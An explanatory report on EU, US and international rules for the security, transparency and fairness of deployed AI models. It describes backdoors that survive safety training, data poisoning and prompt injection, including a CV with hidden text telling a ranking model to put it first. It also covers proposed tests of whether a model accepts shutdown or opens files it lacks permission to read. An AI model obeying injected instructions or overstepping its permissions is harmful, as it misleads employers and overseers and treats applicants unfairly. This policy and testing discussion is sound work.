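# Rules and Ethical Guidelines for the Security, Transparency and Fairness of Deployed AI Models

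## How deployed AI models fail and what kinds of rule apply to them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. A training procedure stores those patterns as numbers called weights. Organisations use such models to sort job applications, read medical scans, filter spam and answer customers' questions. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written rules for them that cover security (whether outsiders can make a model malfunction or extract secret information from it), transparency (what its developers must disclose about it) and fairness (whether it works worse for some groups of people than for others). Most of these rules apply to models in actual use, so it helps to know when use begins and who is responsible for it.

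### Deployment, providers and deployers

For engineers, deployment is the stage at which a model goes into a live environment, for instance inside a company's application or behind an interface that other programs can query. This definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards.

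The law needs a more precise definition of when deployment begins, because legal duties must start on a particular day. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses two events. Both appear in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. "Placing on the market" means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, whether to a customer or for the developer's own operations. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use therefore comes under the Act even if it never sells the model. The Act does not cover research and testing before either event, except for tests under real-world conditions.

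The Act divides most duties between two parties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a tool that screens CVs, the firm is the provider and the employer that uses it to screen applications is the deployer. In sensitive areas like this one, the provider has the heavier duties. It must run a risk-management process, test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and keep the technical documentation for ten years. The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, check that the input data under its control suit the purpose, monitor the tool in operation, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it.

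The split roughly follows what each party can see. The provider knows the training data and can change the weights, but only the deployer meets the applicants, and it usually knows little about how the model was built. Both may miss a failure that can be detected only by combining their knowledge, so the Act also requires them to share information with each other.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants seems to fit the last case. The original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That exception is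 generous, since a line in the terms of use might satisfy it. The employer would then have to rely on another provision, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access.

### Failures that an attacker causes

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the attack, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The stage matters most for understanding the rules, because a test of the finished model may come too late to catch tampering during training.

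An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a deployed model give a wrong answer. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs, and others have printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape a face-recognition system or pass for another person. In the research literature, the attacker usually computes the alteration. An attacker who has the model's weights can work out which small change to each pixel will shift its output most. Real attackers may skip this calculation. Researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

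In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes some of the training data to change the resulting model. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours users had corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down. Large language models are open to a less noticeable form of poisoning because they learn from text collected across the web. Some publishers distribute training datasets only as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

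Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Ordinary test images lack the patch, so a good score on them does not rule out a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work in which backdoors in language models survived later training, including safety training. An organisation that adapts someone else's model can therefore inherit a backdoor without knowing it.

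Prompt injection is specific to language models and similar systems. These models receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. Anyone who can write to a page that the model will read can therefore plant a command there. For example, someone might add a sentence to a web page saying that an AI assistant may not use its search function, and the assistant's user would then lose that function. An injected command can do more damage when the model can also take actions, such as sending messages or running code. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user, rather than a third party, tries to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions.

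The last two attacks steal all or part of the model. Attackers can steal its weights by breaking into the computers that hold them, an ordinary cyberattack that the NIST taxonomy leaves out. The taxonomy does cover model extraction, in which the attacker sends many queries and infers details of the model from the replies. This method cannot produce an exact copy, and even a functionally equivalent model is very hard to compute in general. But researchers have recovered the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models through queries alone. Stolen weights are valuable and also make other attacks easier, since the thief can compute adversarial examples directly or retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

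Training data can leak too. Researchers have extracted fragments of copyrighted *New York Times* articles from language models by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue. In a membership inference attack, the attacker only wants to know whether a given record was in the training data. Even this can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

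A common method of membership inference works because training reduces a model's error on its training examples. The attacker measures the model's error, or loss, L(x) on a record x and guesses that x was in the training data if L(x) < τ, where the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples. This method can wrongly flag unseen records that are easy to predict and miss training records that are hard to predict.

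### Failures that need no attacker

The NIST taxonomy excludes flaws such as plain inaccuracy, which arise without an adversary. Two of them matter a great deal for regulation.

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs x that a model receives, P(x), or in how the correct answers y relate to those inputs, P(y|x). Either change can make a trained model less accurate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The patients and their illnesses are the same, but the images look different, and a model trained on the old ones may misread them. A model can also cause its own drift. A film recommender shapes what its users watch, their tastes shift in response, and the new viewing data differ from its training data.

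Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy for drift, but it can expose a model to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors of attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain because the plant's normal readings change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a faulty sensor while operators are collecting the retraining data can train the detector to ignore a later, real attack. Security and reliability are therefore hard to regulate separately.

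Unequal error rates between groups are easy to miss because a single accuracy figure averages over everyone. Suppose a screening tool handles 1,000 people, 900 from one group and 100 from another, and makes 36 mistakes in the larger group and 14 in the smaller. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its error rate is 4% for the larger group and 14% for the smaller. A shortage of training examples from the smaller group could produce this gap without anyone intending it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, mentions that such biases in risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences can shut certain groups out of public services.

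### Guidelines, commitments, standards and statutes

The rules that address these failures differ in who writes them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

An ethical guideline describes what a good system should be like and carries no penalty. The best-known European example is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. Under these guidelines, systems should, among other things, reliably behave as intended and keep unintended harm to a minimum. Guidelines can influence later legislation. Nolte and colleagues, for example, treat this document as the conceptual basis of the AI Act.

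A voluntary commitment is a promise by a particular company, for example to test its models before release. It is more specific than a guideline, and outsiders can publicly hold the company to it, but the company can normally withdraw it. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, make commitments binding if a company offers them while the Office is investigating it. The Office can then fine the company for breaking them.

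A technical standard sets out methods, measurements or quality levels in detail. Following one is optional, but European product law gives providers a strong incentive to do so. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A provider that doesn't follow it has to show compliance by other means. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models may also rely on a code of practice that has passed an official assessment, but according to the European Union these codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of compliance.

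A statute binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it. But it tends to be vaguer about technical matters than the other three kinds of rule, because legislators cannot rewrite it each time a new attack appears.

Software that reads X-rays illustrates how these instruments fit together. The AI Act's security article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but does not define that level numerically. A harmonised standard would specify which disturbances to test for and how to measure their effect. The provider then needs a technical defence such as adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Finally, a test on new altered images provides evidence in the form of an error rate, which an inspector can compare with a threshold set beforehand.

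Any of these links can fail. If there is no standard, provider and inspector may disagree about what "appropriate" means. The defence may protect the model but leave the software around it exposed. This is a real danger because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, the Act mostly regulates whole systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly studies models. The strength of the evidence also depends on the quality of the test. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

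### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions, sets transparency duties for some others, and imposes few requirements on the rest.

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, and existing law already requires an outside body to assess that product. In the second, the system serves a purpose in one of the areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A system in a listed area is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The provider initially decides whether its system is exempt and must document that decision.

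Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have a separate set of duties that apply regardless of what anyone later builds with the model. The most capable models are classed as having systemic risk, and their providers have further duties, including on security. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the model's provider for the model.

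The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and changed the dates of several stages. The current dates are below.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the duty to mark AI-generated content |
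| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

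The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed areas and in August 2027 for products, and were delayed by sixteen and twelve months respectively. European Union lawmakers explain the delays in the regulation's recitals, the passages that set out their reasons. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver by 30 April 2025. The lawmakers argued that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance without justification. The duties are hard to apply before the standards exist because the statute leaves its technical content to them.

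Besides the postponement, the amending regulation softens the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. The regulation also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and has the Commission add equivalent requirements to machinery law. It extends several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It widens the permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, and replaces a planned mandatory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one.

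The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the delay itself. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The lawmakers specified that a provider that has sold one unit in time may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years outside the high-risk rules, as long as its design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline. The exemption fits poorly with what is known about drift, because a model that nobody updates is the kind most likely to stop reflecting the people it is used to assess.

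The United States has no single counterpart to the AI Act, and its federal measures are largely voluntary, including NIST's attack taxonomy. Binding duties come mainly from individual states, whose laws tend to cover one subject at a time, such as hiring tools or training data.

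## Ethical guidelines and voluntary commitments

Organisations wrote most of the well-known ethical guidelines for AI between 2016 and 2021, before the European Union or the United States had any general AI law. Because guidelines carry no penalties, their value depends on whether they change what companies build or the laws legislators later pass, and there is some evidence on both.

### What the main guidelines ask for

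In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the Recommendation, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. The organisations behind a system should tell people when they are dealing with AI. Where "feasible and useful", they should also explain the data and logic behind an output, and people harmed by the output should get enough information to challenge it. The Recommendation covers fairness in less detail, listing it with dignity, privacy and labour rights but offering no test for whether a system is fair.

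The OECD revised its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. Under the revised version, people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The revision also gives more detail on what organisations should disclose. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that sign up to it are expected to do their best to carry it out.

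The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, came out a month before the OECD text. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, including technical robustness and safety, transparency, and a combined requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. A year later, the group turned these requirements into the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a set of questions about an organisation's AI system that the organisation both answers and assesses itself.

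UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. The Recommendation lists four values and ten principles, including safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, and transparency and explainability. It has a wider scope than the other two texts and gives more attention to countries at different levels of development.

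### Shared words and different meanings

These texts look much alike, and a survey from the same period found the resemblance to be general. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 sets of principles or guidelines. Companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The researchers coded the texts for ethical principles and found eleven. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

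| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm, including security) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

The counts probably overstate how much the documents agree. A document counted towards justice and fairness if it mentioned bias, accessibility, redress or any of about a dozen related ideas, so two documents could both count without sharing any requirement.

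Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines differed in how they interpreted a principle, why they considered it important, what and whom they applied it to, and how it should be implemented. To increase transparency, some guidelines recommended that companies publish source code, while others recommended that they describe a system's limitations. Audits were supported mainly by data protection offices and non-profits, whereas companies tended to propose technical solutions. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness or bias, although discrimination is the one of the three that the law commonly prohibits.

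### From a principle to an auditor's record

The differences grow when someone has to apply a principle. For example, when a tool uses a language model to rank job applicants, an applicant can hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to put that CV first, which is a simple prompt injection. The OECD principle on robustness clearly applies, since this misuse is foreseeable, but it does not specify how often the trick may succeed before the tool stops functioning "appropriately".

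NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is more specific about what organisations should do. *Toward Secure and Compliant AI* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) summarises its four functions as governance, mapping, measurement and management. Measurement includes evaluating a system's security and resilience and documenting the results. For the CV tool, mapping would identify hidden text as a risk, and measurement would estimate how often it works. However, a team measures only the risks it has mapped, and the applicants who would lose out to a cheat usually have no say in which risks those are.

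ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, makes the task a control, meaning a practice that an organisation must have in place and that an auditor can inspect. The standard covers the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work (its AI management system), and outside bodies can certify that the organisation conforms. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and by what criteria, but the organisation chooses the criteria. One provider might accept a 5% success rate for hidden instructions and another only 0.1%, and both could satisfy the control. Arora and Hastings also describe the standard as expensive for small firms and mainly concerned with high-level compliance.

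*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends red-teaming and stress-testing a high-risk system before it goes into use, then logging prompt injections and continuously monitoring the attack success rate. Suppose a provider tests its CV tool on 400 CVs with hidden instructions, and the model obeys the instructions in 12 of them. The provider records an attack success rate of 12/400, or 3%, which is below its limit of 5%. An auditor can then check the test files, the arithmetic and the signature on the record.

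The record covers only the wordings that the testers thought of, and real applicants may find better ones. A rate per CV also understates the risk in a large pool. If 50 applicants use the trick and each succeeds independently with probability 0.03, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. The employer's ranking could therefore be wrong more often than not, even if the paperwork is complete and correct.

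*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) suggests that an internal audit team start from the company's declared principles, work out what would count as the product failing to meet them, and look for those failures before release. This would help with the mapping problem, although the auditors would still be the company's own employees.

### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the hard part of ethics is translating principles into practice, and that AI development is poorly equipped to do this. AI guidelines had converged on principles much like the short list used in medical ethics, which has had real influence. Mittelstadt attributed that influence to four features of medicine that AI development lacks.

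Doctors have a common aim, the patient's health, and a formal duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas developers in a company answer to its shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history and has revised its norms after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Institutions such as ethics committees and licensing boards turn its principles into rules for particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, but a programmer expelled from a professional association can keep programming.

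People can agree that AI should be fair and still disagree, reasonably and sincerely, about what fairness requires. Their agreement on the word doesn't support any particular rule derived from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own defence. In the CV example, the worldwide consensus on robustness is no reason to accept 5% rather than 0.1%. Mittelstadt also warned that declarations of principle can do harm by giving policymakers a reason not to regulate.

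One could reply that principles never had to be sufficient on their own, and that they helped prepare for legislation. Mittelstadt accepted that the approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data companies process.

### The EU guidelines and the AI Act

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on its approach to AI, which it describes as "largely inspired" by the expert group's work. The AI Act followed in 2024. Its recitals include the EU guidelines' seven requirements as non-binding principles, and most of the seven also have a counterpart in the articles.

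| Requirement of 2019 | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and management of data (privacy itself stays mostly with data protection law) |
| Transparency | Article 13: information for deployers; Article 50: notices to the public |
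| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: examining data for bias and acting on it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly Article 95: voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11, 12 and 17: risk management, documentation, logs and quality management |

The Act also adopted the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *OECD updates AI principles*.

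So the guidelines did not keep Europe from regulating, and they probably influenced the form of its regulation. But this only partly answers the critics. Most of the duties in the table apply only to high-risk systems, and even the earliest of those duties will take effect more than eight years after the guidelines appeared. The Act also creates nothing like a doctor's duty to put the patient first. The wording is still vague, too. The OECD wanted systems to function "appropriately", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. The law added the sanctions that Mittelstadt found missing, but it left standards bodies to translate the principles into practice.

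Some supporters of the guidelines think that too little of them was kept. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, objected in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) that the first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had dropped the word "trustworthy" and referred only to EU law, without any other principles or values. In ALLAI's view, the AI Act deals with the "lawful" part of trustworthiness and leaves the ethical and robust parts to be addressed elsewhere. That seems too strong for high-risk systems, which the law now requires to be robust. It is more persuasive for the many systems outside the high-risk class.

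### Whether a code changes developers' decisions

A code of ethics might also work more directly, by influencing the people who write software. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body that describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

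The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios were adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests.

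The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, developers could either copy company data to a personal drive and work at home or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code chose to stay (41 of 49), as did 84% of those who had not (47 of 56).

The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. On a scenario about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose one of the answers, against 46% of those who did not. With about fifty people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the contrast. The researchers measured only what people said they would do, and the scenarios concerned general software work rather than AI.

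Another result suggests that knowing about a real scandal might work better. Nineteen students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them said they would build the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to do so (p = 0.013). Knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, so the students who recognised it may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's point that medicine's norms developed from its scandals. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis that found no discernible effect on unethical behaviour from the mere existence of a code, but did find an effect from codes that organisations enforced and built into their culture.

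### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined them. The commitments include red-teaming models, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing information about models' limitations and effects on fairness.

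Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

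The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content had the highest average of any commitment, at 92%, but this figure is misleading because companies with no audio or image models automatically received full marks.

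Protection of model weights scored lowest. Its three indicators were a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this commitment in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, whereas the detailed table gives it full marks. Counting Palantir as zero produces the lower figure. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

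Those companies may still protect their weights. The commitments required companies to publish information about their models but not about their security measures, and a company may have good reason to keep those details from potential thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The study therefore measures what outsiders can verify and cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' conduct. Yet each security indicator was publicly met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

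Vague wording also caused problems. The companies had promised to protect children, and Meta received the point for this commitment because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, fit each company's role, and require public progress reports. The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 go further in one respect by agreeing to hire outside auditors.

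### Company codes of 2026

More recently, companies have published codes for the models themselves. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to *THE Journal*'s report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

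An outsider with access to a model could test both demands. One test would set a task that the model can complete only by opening a file it has no permission to read, and count how often it opens the file instead of reporting failure. Another would order the model to stop halfway through a job. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so a poor result today would not count against the code. Running the tests now and repeating them on later models could show whether the code makes a difference.

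Compliance with OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is harder to check. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says it has reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. This may produce better behaviour, but it gives examiners fewer clear violations to look for. Outsiders can compare successive versions of the text and test whether a model respects the firm boundaries that OpenAI has kept. But when a model has to weigh care for a user against what the user asked for, two fair-minded examiners may disagree about whether it followed the Spec.

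## Rules that require security testing

Governments have done more to turn promises to test into legal requirements in security than in any other area. These requirements differ in who must test and what they must look for, and under most of them the tester decides what result is good enough.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that each system reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintains it throughout its lifecycle. The duty to test comes from the EU AI Act's rules on risk management, not from Article 15 itself, which determines what the tests need to show.

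It lists five things to guard against: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components that go into a model), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them, but only "where appropriate". Prompt injection is not on the list, but a provider can hardly ignore it, because a more general sentence requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That description fits a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV well, but it fits a user who jailbreaks a chatbot less well, because the user is authorised to use it. Nolte and colleagues would still treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter.

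"Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They count a vulnerability as AI-specific if replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove it. Hidden instructions in a CV exploit this kind of vulnerability, since a fixed keyword filter would not process them as instructions. A stolen administrator password would give the thief access to either system, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific.

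The Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so a provider reading their work has to decide which legal category each result belongs to. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this difference may be intentional, since a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers. Oddly, it means testers must apply a stricter standard when mud makes a car misread a road sign than when a vandal's sticker covers the same part of the sign.

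Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, makes the distinction even less clear. Its definition of a cyber threat includes accidents, and a certificate issued under it can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the "appropriate" level of resilience depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The remaining risk must be acceptable but need not be zero. The required level can therefore rise after release as defences improve, and the provider has to keep reviewing it.

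The choice of metric can matter as much as the level required. Researchers usually measure robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary test data and its accuracy on altered data. Suppose a system reads 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a disease, and detects 45 of them. After an attacker alters the images, it detects only 25, and its other answers stay the same. Overall accuracy has dropped by only two percentage points, but the share of disease cases it detects has dropped from 90% to 50%. Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use but lets them choose the metrics. Nolte and colleagues want standards to specify how providers should choose them.

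### Two standards and the tasks they set

prEN 18282 is meant to fill in the details of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, sent the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026. It is still a draft and carries a warning against calling it a European Standard, so following it does not yet give a provider a presumption of compliance.

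The draft expands the article's list into separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five threats. This makes 25 groups of measures, plus a clause on generative models. Before choosing measures, the provider describes the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and works out which risks are relevant.

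The CV-ranking tool's provider would record that the tool reads files from strangers who gain by manipulating it. The draft's term for the hidden-text trick is indirect prompt injection. To prevent it, the provider might remove any text that a human reader could not see. To detect it, the tool might compare the extracted text with an image of the page. A recruiter could respond by reading the flagged CVs personally.

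The provider must then test whether these measures work. The draft has clauses on poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red-teaming, and on the events that trigger a test. One clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which can determine the result of a test. An applicant who knows only that the employer uses some AI tool will probably try a phrase found online, whereas one with access to the same tool can try hundreds of phrases at home and submit the most effective one.

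The published abstract of prEN 18282 says the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, which Article 15 lacks. But the draft's clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds that suit both a CV-screening tool and a system that grades exams. The draft also allows alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its documentation. Nolte and colleagues noticed that Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but only technical ones for cybersecurity. The draft goes further than the law by covering both technical and organisational measures for cybersecurity, though its annex of organisational controls is only a recommendation.

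A second standard is already final. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, approved *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, except those that researchers never intend to deploy.

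In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI requires developers to make sure that every model or system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. The organisations that deploy it must also test it before use, with the developers' support, and anyone who builds on a released model must rerun its evaluations. ETSI only recommends that companies use independent testers, and that developers share their findings, check whether outputs let users reverse-engineer the model, and repeat the security tests after a major update. A company could therefore meet the testing requirements using its own staff, without sharing the results with its customers or repeating the tests after a major update.

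The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry (2025) for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports, so a provider that follows it should not expect a legal presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The standard may have more influence through contracts, because it requires organisations that work with an outside provider to carry out due diligence and recommends that they make sure the provider also follows the standard.

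### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Testers under this article mostly look for ways the model could do serious damage by itself or help someone attack others, whereas Article 15 testing is about finding ways to attack the system.

The article requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement is the closest of the four to Article 15, but it covers theft of the model's weights more than wrong answers.

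The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these sentences into commitments. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and find its own way to prove that it does.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. An evaluation of the risk of cyberattacks might go as follows.

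The provider begins with a threat model. For example, a criminal gang that can rent computers and run existing tools, but cannot write new attack software, uses the AI model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The provider then defines risk tiers by what the AI model can do and decides which tier would be unacceptable without further safeguards. It might choose the tier at which the model can carry out the whole break-in, unaided, on 20% of a set of simulated networks.

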